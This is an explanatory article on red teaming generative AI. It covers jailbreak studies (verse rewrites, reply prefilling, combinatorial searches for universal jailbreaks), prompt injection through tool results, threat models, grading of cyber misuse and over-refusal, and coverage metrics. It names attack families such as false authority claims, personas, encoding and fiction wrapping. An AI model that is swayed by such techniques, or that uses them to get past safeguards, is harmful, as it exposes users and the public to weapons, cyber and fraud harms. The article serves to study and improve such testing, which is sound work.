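# Adversarial testing of generative AI systems

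## What adversarial testing is and why generative models are hard to test

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, so that its developer finds weaknesses before an attacker or ordinary user does. It is more commonly called red teaming, because the tester plays the enemy, or "red", side. Most of the work concerns generative models, which produce text, images, code or actions in response to an input, and especially large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A system might fail by explaining how to make a weapon, leaking someone's private data, or sending money because a web page it read contained an instruction to do so.

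In late 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues published *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, a test of 25 models from nine providers. They took 1,200 harmful requests from a public benchmark, spread evenly over twelve kinds of hazard, and sent each one once to every model in plain prose. About 8% of the answers were unsafe. They then had another model rewrite every request as verse, keeping what it asked for, and sent each verse once. The unsafe share rose to 43%, although nobody had tuned the verses to a particular model or sent follow-up messages. It rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models but only from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better on verse than on prose. All of these models are about a year old or more, so the figures describe that generation. For most of the 25, refusal of the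 plain request was poor evidence that the model would refuse the same request in other words.

The verses had to get past the models' safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a harmful output or action, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers or monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A judge decides which answers are unsafe, and can be a person, a rule (such as a list of refusal phrases to look for) or another model. Bisconti and colleagues used three judge models to assess the roughly 60,000 answers and took the majority vote, then had people label 600 of the answers as a check.

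### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and the term itself dates from the United States of the early 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had computer specialists play attackers against classified systems. Commercial "tiger teams" followed in the 1990s. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red team". Less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to then.

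In computer security, red teaming has a fairly clear aim, which is to gain unauthorised access to a particular network or building. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from a workshop of academics, officials and companies that AI testers have no comparable agreement on what it means to "break" a model, and no settled best practice. Some use "red teaming" for any safety testing, adversarial or not, while others conflate it with capability elicitation, which means finding out what a system can do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a branch of security red teaming that has to deal with new failure modes. Majumdar and colleagues are more critical, arguing that AI companies mostly probe models they have already built, whereas the military exercise was meant to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone committed to it.

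### Why the same prompt can get two different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of drawing it is

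$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often, while a low one concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens. At temperature zero, the model takes the top-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request in only two ways. At temperature 1, it has a 99% chance of starting a refusal and a 1% chance of starting a real answer. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, but one who asks a few hundred times should expect a few answers. Dividing the scores by the temperature $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so at temperature 2 the 99-to-1 odds of a refusal shrink to about 10 to 1 and the answer comes up about 9% of the time, while at temperature 0.5 they grow to 9,801 to 1. Real models choose among far more than two openings,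 but the first few tokens still strongly affect whether the model refuses. Safety training mostly shapes those tokens, and every later token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens as an answer tends to continue as one.

Random sampling can change whether a model refuses a prompt. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that at temperature 2, well above the usual settings, seven small and medium-sized models kept on average 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested the ordinary range by giving 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen ran each prompt five times at each temperature, each time with a different random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.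 At temperature 1, the label changed between seeds for 19.4% of prompts.

At temperature 0 it still changed for 7.8%, even though greedy decoding is supposed to be deterministic. Larsen's likely explanation is that graphics processors round their arithmetic slightly differently from run to run, which occasionally changes which token is chosen. Some of the flips also came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical replies. The instability varied widely by subject. Around nine in ten of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm, so much of the instability concerns cases where it is unclear that the model should refuse at all.

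Sampling a model many times reveals far more failures than testing it once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no rewording or trickery, and sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. With a single greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so comparing single answers would have missed a real difference between the two. The most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Part of the rise may be false alarms, because an automated judge that reads 10,000 answers per request will make some mistakes. Olmo's result limits how large that part can be, at least for plain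 refusals, because a judge that wrongly flagged even one refusal in a thousand would have marked nearly every request as a failure. Rare harmful outputs still matter in heavily used models, since a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces about one a day.

Evidence on large commercial models is thinner. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts that six production models had refused once, excluding the plainly harmful set, and sent each prompt four more times. Depending on the model, about 2% to 15% of the prompts drew both refusals and answers. Jordan treats these shares as orders of magnitude only, because they depend heavily on how one counts replies on which the judges disagree. The shares also do not measure how often a seriously harmful request would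 get through.

### The model and the system around it

People usually use a model as part of a product that has other components. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, come before anything the user types. Classifiers, which are separate models or probes of the main model's internal activity, flag harmful inputs or outputs. The product may give the model tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a way to run code. The company also keeps logs, controls who gets an account and can shut accounts down. Several safeguards can therefore stand between a request and a harmful result.

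In mid-2026, Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to everyone, and its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying the model's abilities into a rival, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with some of these safeguards lifted. A finding about what "the model" will do in a cyberattack could therefore hold for one product but not the other.

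A tester can easily mistake a block by a separate classifier for a refusal by the model. When Jordan ran 7,664 prompts from public test sets through Claude Opus 5, the model refused 790, and a separate Anthropic classifier stopped another 794 before or during the reply. About half of what a tester would record as the model's caution came from a component that Anthropic can retune or remove without changing the model.

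Tools also expose an AI system to prompt injection, an attack that a chatbot without tools mostly escapes. Someone hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions divert it from its user's task. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, but is often the victim of a prompt injection, and the attacker may never have had an account. Testing the model alone is unlikely to reveal such a failure, because it depends on the system's access to a mailbox or browser. CSET found that most exercises nonetheless look at single models. Majumdar and colleagues argue for testing models as part of a wider examination of the whole system, from the first idea for it to its retirement.

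### What ordinary software testing takes for granted

A programmer can test a tax calculator by entering an income and comparing the result with the tax given in the specification. If the calculator passes, it will keep passing unless somebody changes the code. Generative models make it harder to specify the right output, to check a result against it, and to count on a test that passed once to pass again.

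A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible strings of just ten tokens. A calculator that multiplies two 30-digit numbers has even more possible inputs, but programmers can still test it well by sorting the inputs into groups that the program treats alike and trying a few from each group, plus the edge cases. The natural way to group a language model's inputs is by meaning, but meaning is an unreliable guide to how the model will respond. The verses, for example, contained the same requests as the prose. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording with no intent to attack can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

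A model's output can also vary when the input stays the same, so passing a test once does not show that the model will pass it again. A request for help can have thousands of acceptable replies and thousands of unacceptable ones, so testers cannot check the output against a single right answer. A judge has to tell acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, and *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of harmful compliance.

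Generative AI systems also change over time. Only one of the nine commercial models in Jordan's study had a name that referred to a fixed snapshot. Providers can change the models behind the other eight names at any time, so anyone who repeats the experiment may be testing a different model. Companies also change the components around a model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it had set the classifiers strictly and would keep adjusting them. CSET accordingly treats a red team's result as a record of what happened at one time under particular conditions.

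Conventional software has these problems too. Multithreaded programs can behave differently from run to run, and web services can change overnight. But a programmer can usually read the code, find the faulty line and explain why the fix covers a whole group of inputs, which nobody can yet do reliably for a large language model.

### A failure and a failure rate

Red teams produce two kinds of result, which people often confuse. One is an example, which shows that a specific input produced a specific harmful output on a given system and date. A single transcript that a competent person has checked is enough to prove that the failure can happen, without any statistics. A developer also needs an example to start on a repair. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that an example doesn't show how consistently the attack works across requests and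 models, or how much effort it takes. CSET adds that red teaming can show that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

The other product is a measurement of how often failures occur, usually an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals that the tester achieved. The tester has to fix a set of goals, the number of tries for each, the sampling settings and a judge, and the rate means little without them. Bisconti and colleagues reported two rates for verse. The higher, 62%, is for twenty poems that the team wrote by hand for the test. The lower, 43%, is a much better guide to how refusals hold up in general, because it is for verse versions of 1,200 requests that other people had written and can be compared with the 8% rate for the same requests in prose. Both verse rates are for a single try, and an attacker who can try again will succeed more often.

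The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an old open model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. A judge that looked only for stock refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, while a model judge that graded the content of the replies counted a success on 25. Some replies were incoherent or off topic, and the first judge counts such replies as successes if they contain no stock refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the replies, so they could not tell how many of the 25 were also mistakes.

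## Deciding what to test and what counts as a failure

Before running any attacks, a red team has to decide why it is testing, which harms to look for, what to attack, who the attacker is, and how much access and time the attacker gets. It also has to decide what counts as a failure. Two careful teams that make these choices differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

### Purpose

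*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six public exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude. The exercises differed in their purpose, what was tested, who did the testing, the resources and methods they used, and what was done with the results. One looked specifically at risks to national security, but most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Two ran for six or seven months, while crowdworkers in others had 30 to 50 minutes per task. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release a model.

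Feffer and colleagues conclude that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to safety concerns "verges on security theater", or protection for show. They still see value in the testing itself, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The lack of blocked releases is weak evidence against it on its own, since a developer can fix a problem and then release the system. But developers often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were adequate. Incentives are also a problem, because a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, and outside testers who would recommend it usually can't enforce it. The six cases are all from 2023 or earlier, and companies may have done more than they published.

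A team can avoid testing for show by writing down in advance which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a way to do this that starts from the safety case, the developer's detailed argument that its safeguards reduce a risk to an acceptable level. Testers pick out the argument's key assumptions, for example that a filter works in every language, and look for counterexamples. If they find any, the developer has to decide whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work. This method is likely to miss harms that the safety case leaves out.

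### Harms and attackers

A team can give its testers an open brief, such as getting the AI to behave badly, or name a particular harm. An open brief lets testers find harms the team didn't expect, but testers who are short of time tend to try whatever is easy. In one early Anthropic exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some crowdworkers kept returning to the same area of risk because they could get harmful outputs quickly there. Harms that take more effort to produce can then go untested.

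The wording of the instructions given to attackers also affects how often their attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to describe a harm at three levels of detail: a broad area such as physical harm, a narrower one such as loss of life, or the narrower one plus a specific example. Doing this for three areas of harm produced 45 sets of instructions. They gave each set to the same attacker model, which made 22,500 attacks in total on five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). The broadest and the most specific instructions both led to higher success rates than those in between.

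Instructions with examples also did better, and those with explicit definitions of harm did worse. A cautious tester might be wary of these two results on their own, because they come from differences among only five original texts, and something else about those texts could explain them. Human testers may also respond differently from a model. The safer conclusion is that a team mostly finds the kinds of harm it asks for, so it should publish its instructions with its results.

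*From Firewalls to Frontiers* lists common mistakes in choosing which attacker to simulate, including inventing attackers without looking at what real ones do and ignoring easier routes to the same end. A fraudster who can copy a convincing scam email from the web has little need for an elaborate jailbreak. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks testers to compare the model with the tools an attacker already has and to identify the bottleneck the model would remove.

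### What to attack, and with how much access

Testing the bare model is cheaper and makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause, and the results are relevant to every product that uses the model. Testing the full system better reflects what a real attacker would face, including filters that stop some attacks and tools that make others possible. In a guide from Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, testers do both, starting with individual prompts and moving on to the entire system.

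Testers can run a model with its safeguards on, to see whether an attacker can get past them, or with them off, to see how much harm the model could do if someone did. If the unprotected model gives an attacker little useful help, a jailbreak matters much less. For open-weight models, testing without safeguards is also realistic, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI went further and trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk. A closed model may need a similar test if its developer lets customers retrain it, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists as a possible route for attackers.

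Testers with outside access see only what a customer sees, so their results are a reasonable guide to what ordinary attackers can do. Inside access might include the system prompt, the source code, the model's weights or an employee's password. It lets testers find weaknesses faster, including ones that a patient attacker would eventually find from outside, but it can make a weakness look easier to exploit than it is. Researchers have not agreed on how much access to assume. Some papers in the 2024 review assume an attacker who can only send prompts, and others assume one who can tamper with the training data.

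*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes giving red teams access that matches the attacker they imitate. To imitate the best-resourced states, they would get insider credentials, physical access to facilities and full knowledge of the system. That much access makes sense for testing whether a state could break into an AI company, but not for testing whether a dishonest customer can fool a chatbot.

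### A threat model written out

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. Suppose an online shop wants to let a chatbot pay refunds. Its test plan, with the threat model and the rules for judging the result, might look like this:

| Decision | The shop's choice |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the chatbot may pay refunds without staff approval |
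| Attacker | A dishonest customer with one account, no technical skill and a few evenings to spare |
| Goals | 40 refunds that the shop's policy rules out, such as one for an item the customer never bought |
| Target | The complete chatbot, with its filters and refund tool, connected to a copy of the payment system |
| Access | The chat window only |
| Budget | Ten conversations per goal, with up to 20 messages in each |
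| Success for the attacker | The payment log shows the refund; a promise without a payment goes into a separate count |
| Failure in the other direction | The chatbot denies any of 40 refunds that the policy allows |
| Consequence | If the attacker achieves more than two goals, staff keep approving every refund |

If a tester has a 5% chance of reaching a goal in each conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten conversations is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the number of attempts alongside its rates. For example, the 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons is the chance of a break within one attempt.

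The shop's plan leaves out employees, thieves with stolen accounts, and people who hide instructions in product reviews the chatbot reads. Each group needs a separate threat model because their access and goals differ.

*GPT-Red* (2026) defines a threat model for prompt injection and uses it to train an attacker model. The attacker can change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unimportant files, but it cannot touch privileged files such as the user's standing instructions. It can query the target only a limited number of times. Afterwards it sometimes sees the full record of what the target did, and often the probabilities the target gave to its tokens. Someone who plants text on a web page would rarely see that much, although the paper describes the attacker as realistic. The extra information helps find weaknesses, but it probably raises success rates above what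 such an outsider would achieve.

### What a model test misses

The shop's plan covers the whole product, but only after it has been built. Majumdar and colleagues argue that many failures start with decisions about the people and procedures around a model, and that attacking the model will not reveal these failures. They divide a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the shop needs AI for refunds. During design, it would ask whether people will come to rely on the chatbot too much, and during maintenance, whether anyone would notice its decisions slowly getting worse. If staff approve every refund the chatbot recommends, their review does not prevent bad refunds, and testers could not discover this by prompting the model.

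Majumdar and colleagues argue from systems theory and experience in cybersecurity. They don't compare how many failures the two kinds of test find, and they concede that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI. But their point that some failures lie outside the model needs little statistical support. The harder problem is carrying out a seven-stage review, which requires many kinds of expertise and has no obvious stopping point.

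They also see a use for narrow model tests, which can find the limits of a model's abilities, produce edge cases and catch risks in the model before it reaches a product. These tests are easy to repeat with one thing changed, so they work well for comparing models or versions. The developer of an open-weight model may have little else to test before release, because other people will build the systems around it.

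### When attackers and defenders ask for the same thing

The shop can check a payment log to see whether a refund was issued, but most harms need a written rule for what counts as a failure. Without one, people can argue afterwards about whether anything failed. In June 2026, for example, they disagreed over whether a technique used on Claude Fable 5 was a jailbreak. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because so many requests are dual-use, meaning they serve both attackers and defenders. A port scanner, for example, finds the open entry points on a network, which a security team wants to close and a criminal wants to use.

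*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, grades tests for cyber misuse. Before testing starts, testers and clients agree on what counts as a violation. Graders then score the prompt before they read the response, because the same prompt looks more malicious when the response is dangerous than when it is harmless. They score the response separately, by asking what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. For example, a user who gets an explanation instead of working code still has to write the code before using it against a target.

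The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. This rule is sensible but easy to exploit, since an attacker can leave out the target and get the same scanner. Scale's graders do discount cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional security tester, and score what the user is really asking for.

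In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. A judge model, which can make mistakes, marked a response as a violation if it was offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. This gap doesn't describe open-weight models in general, and the closed models also differed widely. Each prompt was a single message, although Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend scoring whole conversations and testing models as coding agents, which is how attackers use them.

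A model could score 0% on this test by refusing everything, so over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing legitimate requests, must also count as a failure. Scale's testers write requests on the same topic in four ways and check that the model is more cautious when the risk is higher. Others measure over-refusal with requests known to be legitimate. Scale Labs used 2,390 real interactions from a student cyber defence competition. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

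People will disagree about where a model should start refusing. *CyberDualEval* (2026) avoids some of this disagreement by not setting a single correct threshold. It splits tasks into phases and checks whether refusals increase as the output gets closer to a usable weapon. However strict the model is, it should help with analysis and refuse to write the exploit, the code that takes advantage of a weakness. A model can pass this check and still be stricter or laxer on the phases in between than a particular company wants, so the company has to choose its own threshold before it can call a result a failure.

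### The order of work in the OWASP manual

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase as it appeared in the draft OWASP published for comment in July.

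The decision about purpose comes first here too, because planning covers the objectives, the mix of skills on the team and the rules of engagement. The team learns some of what it needs to know about the target later, during reconnaissance, when it gathers information about the system's design and defences, and during mapping, when it lists every point where someone could reach or influence the system. This suits testers who start with little documentation, as a real attacker would. A developer testing its own product already knows most of this information and can settle the target and access before the test.

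In the draft, testers rate the severity of findings in the sixth phase and calculate measures such as the attack success rate in the seventh, after the attacks. A team that waited until then to define success could easily fit the definition to whatever it had found. Teams should therefore define success during planning.

In the fifth phase, persistence, testers check whether an attack can outlast a single chat session, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory. If the refund chatbot keeps notes on its customers, one successful lie might make every later conversation easier for the attacker. The shop's testers would miss this if they reset the chatbot before each of the ten conversations, so the plan should also state what the chatbot remembers between tries.

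## Covering the range of possible attacks

The shop's plan calls for ten conversations on each of 40 refund goals but doesn't specify what the testers should write, so they could spend all 400 conversations on variations of one lie. To cover more kinds of attack, a team divides the possible inputs into groups and tries several from each, since one failed attack is weak evidence that the others in its group would fail.

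### Six ways to divide the inputs

Teams can divide inputs by harm (what the attacker wants), technique (how the attacker builds the request), language, medium, length of conversation and entry point. Techniques include claiming authority, wrapping the request in fiction, and encoding it so that a filter can't read it. The medium might be typed text, a picture of text or speech. An entry point is anywhere an attacker's words can get into the system. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five: the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, the current message, tools and their results, and follow-up messages. Customers using a shop's chatbot can reach only some of these. A software developer who pays for direct access to a model can often write the system prompt and invent earlier turns as well.

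Ten harms, 30 techniques, ten languages, three media, three lengths and four entry points make 108,000 combinations, and each needs more than one try because the system's answers vary. A team can drop the combinations that its threat model rules out. It can also use pairwise testing, a software engineering method that includes every pair of values in at least one test. For example, every technique would be tried in every language. This would take a few hundred tests here, but it would miss many failures that occur only when three particular values are combined.

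### How a high success rate can hide poor coverage

Suppose two of the shop's testers, Ana and Ben, each make 120 tries. Ana finds that the chatbot accepts the claim that a manager has approved the refund, and she keeps using that lie. Ben makes ten tries in each cell of a grid, which shows how many succeeded.

| Refund sought | Claim a manager approved it | Plead hardship | Write in another language | Spread the request over many messages |
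|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item never bought | Ana 36 of 40, Ben 9 of 10 | Ben 0 of 10 | Ben 4 of 10 | Ben 2 of 10 |
| Return period over | Ana 36 of 40, Ben 9 of 10 | Ben 0 of 10 | Ben 0 of 10 | Ben 3 of 10 |
| Item already refunded | Ana 36 of 40, Ben 9 of 10 | Ben 1 of 10 | Ben 0 of 10 | Ben 0 of 10 |

Ana's success rate is 90% and Ben's is 31%, but Ana found one technique that works and Ben found four. If the shop makes the chatbot check for a manager's approval, a repeat of Ana's test will show a success rate near zero, even though the other three techniques still work.

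Coverage can mean the share of cells a tester has tried, which is 3 of 12 for Ana and 12 of 12 for Ben. It can also mean the share in which at least one attack worked, which is 3 of 12 for Ana and 7 of 12 for Ben. The second share rises with the tester's skill and falls as the product gets safer, so a low value is hard to interpret without the first.

In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, found something similar to Ana's result. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, they report that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When they supplied the opening of the model's reply, using the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%. This is one very serious weakness, and the 99.4% figure doesn't show how many others the model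 has.

### Counting distinct techniques

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, measured how far success rate and variety can diverge in prompt injection. Their program, AutoPI, attacked an AI agent running on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in about 950 scenarios from AgentDojo. In this public benchmark, the agent uses tools such as a mailbox or a bank account and encounters text that an attacker has planted.

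AutoPI ran two kinds of search, each with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The first started from one of AgentDojo's attack templates and rewrote it after each failure. It succeeded in 67.0% of the scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques on the researchers' list. The second wrote a new attack for every technique on the list and then reworked the ones that failed. It succeeded in only 42.9% of the scenarios but used 31 techniques.

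PIAtlas is a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how an attacker builds the text. It leaves out the attacker's goal and where the text appears, because a list that puts "phishing" beside "role play" mixes goals with techniques. Its six broad classes, which include social engineering and obfuscation, divide into 34 techniques. The version AutoPI used divides these further into 132 sub-techniques.

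To count techniques, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 read the first successful attack in each scenario three times, in separate sessions. The model listed every sub-technique it found, and a technique counted if it appeared in at least two of the three lists. The model did not see which program had written the attack or which technique the program had aimed for. Hiding this information matters because models don't always write what a tester asks for. Only 73% of the successful attacks from AutoPI's sweep contained the requested sub-technique.

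AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it wrote its attacks from the same list that the researchers used for the count. They therefore also compared the attacks without the list, using two text-embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that similar texts are close together. The sweep's attacks were more varied than the rewritten template's under one model and about equally varied under the other. The count of techniques clearly conflicts with the success rate, but the size of the difference in variety depends on the measure.

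Programs that aim only for success tend to behave like Ana. A rival program trained to maximise success broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's sweep, but over 99% of its successful attacks used claims of authority. Damianakis and Psounis also quote results from ASPIRE, another testing program, which counts each combination of consequence, method and environment as a separate vulnerability. A search that only refined what already worked found 24 vulnerabilities with a success rate of 45.5%, compared with 81 vulnerabilities and a rate of 40.0% for one that only looked for new ones.

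A missing technique can make a model look safer than it is. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which a model resists the best available attack of class $c$. If a test tries only the classes in $S$, out of all the classes in $C$, then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \ge \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

The test's worst result can match the true worst case only if $S$ includes the class of attack the system is weakest against. Even a test that allows every class may include too few attacks from that one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, after 150 attempts at each. When the attacker was limited to text that imitates a new conversation turn, the model resisted in only 36%.

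Variety also matters because developers train models on the attacks that testers find. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added attacks to a model's training data that clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a model on AutoPI's attacks, so it is unknown whether their wider range would produce a safer model.

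### FAR.AI's search through 100 million combinations

Each attack in AutoPI's sweep used one sub-technique. Real attackers combine techniques, and there are soon too many combinations to test them all. Timm and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, therefore sampled combinations in a study of how well commercial models resist requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

They collected 67 building blocks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote many of them, since companies tend to block well-known prompts word for word. The collection has four kinds of block:

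- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example as the missing part of an invented document
- 21 augmentations, which add something to the attack without carrying the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 transformations, which change the form of the text by encoding it or turning it into an image
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply

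A complete attack, which the researchers call a variant, has one core strategy, any number of compatible augmentations, at most one transformation and possibly a follow-up. The augmentations account for most of the possibilities. If each of the 21 can be present or absent, there are $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, ways to choose them, before counting the choices for the other blocks. After removing invalid combinations, Timm and colleagues still had more than 100 million variants.

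The testers tried 1,500 attack variants. A program drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500, also dividing them equally among the core strategies but choosing the remaining blocks based on how well they had worked before. A random sample of 1,000 can give a fair estimate of how common working variants are, even among 100 million, but it can easily miss rare ones.

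The researchers also wrote 360 attack goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are requests for dangerous technical details with no stated motive, and half are plainly malicious. Without a jailbreak, the models almost always refused. Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, complied with 15 of the 360 in at least one of ten tries, and the other three models complied with at most one each.

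Trying every variant on every goal would have taken 2.16 million attacks across four models, so Timm and colleagues screened the variants in three stages. They judged each variant separately for each model and area:

| Stage | Goals per area | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | At least 50%, or 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | At least 50%, or 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | At least 75%, or 54 |

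A variant that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area. The first stage took 240,000 attacks and removed most of the weak variants. Because it tested each variant on only eight goals, it may also have discarded some universal jailbreaks, but probably few. If the results are independent, a variant that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of succeeding on fewer than four of the eight goals.

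### What the search found

Timm and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models in the week of 13 July. They counted every variant that was universal in at least one of the five areas.

| Model | Random variants that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert variants that were universal (of 500) | Average cost per universal jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
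| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too wide for details of the method to explain. The judge models missed nearly a quarter of the true successes, so the real counts are probably higher. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at a slight disadvantage in the first stage because they ran at a medium reasoning setting while the other two ran at their highest. Longer reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. But all 360 goals are harmful, so the study doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the two stronger systems would also have blocked.

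The results also show the value of testing each type of harm separately. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so a test confined to biology would have rated them all alike. The companies' systems also blocked a larger share of direct requests before the model answered in biology than in any other area, at least 80% for every model. Google's system blocked nearly all direct requests about biology but none about explosives or cyberattacks.

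Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert mostly sharpened attacks on known weak points instead of finding new ones. The random and expert success rates ranked the ten pairings of these two models with the five areas in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. This gives their conclusion some support, but the expert had to choose from the same 67 blocks, so the study can't show whether experts free to invent their own techniques would find new weak points.

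### How many different jailbreaks, and at what cost

The 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are not 385 separate weaknesses, since many share most of their blocks. Timm and colleagues measure how similar two variants are by dividing the number of blocks they share by the number that appear in either, after leaving out any block that every variant contains. This overlap, written $\rho_{ij}$ for variants $i$ and $j$, runs from 0 for variants with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. If $n$ successful variants count equally, the effective number of different ones is

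$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij}}$$

where the sum includes each variant's overlap of 1 with itself. Ten variants with nothing in common give $100/10 = 10$, while ten identical ones give $100/100 = 1$.

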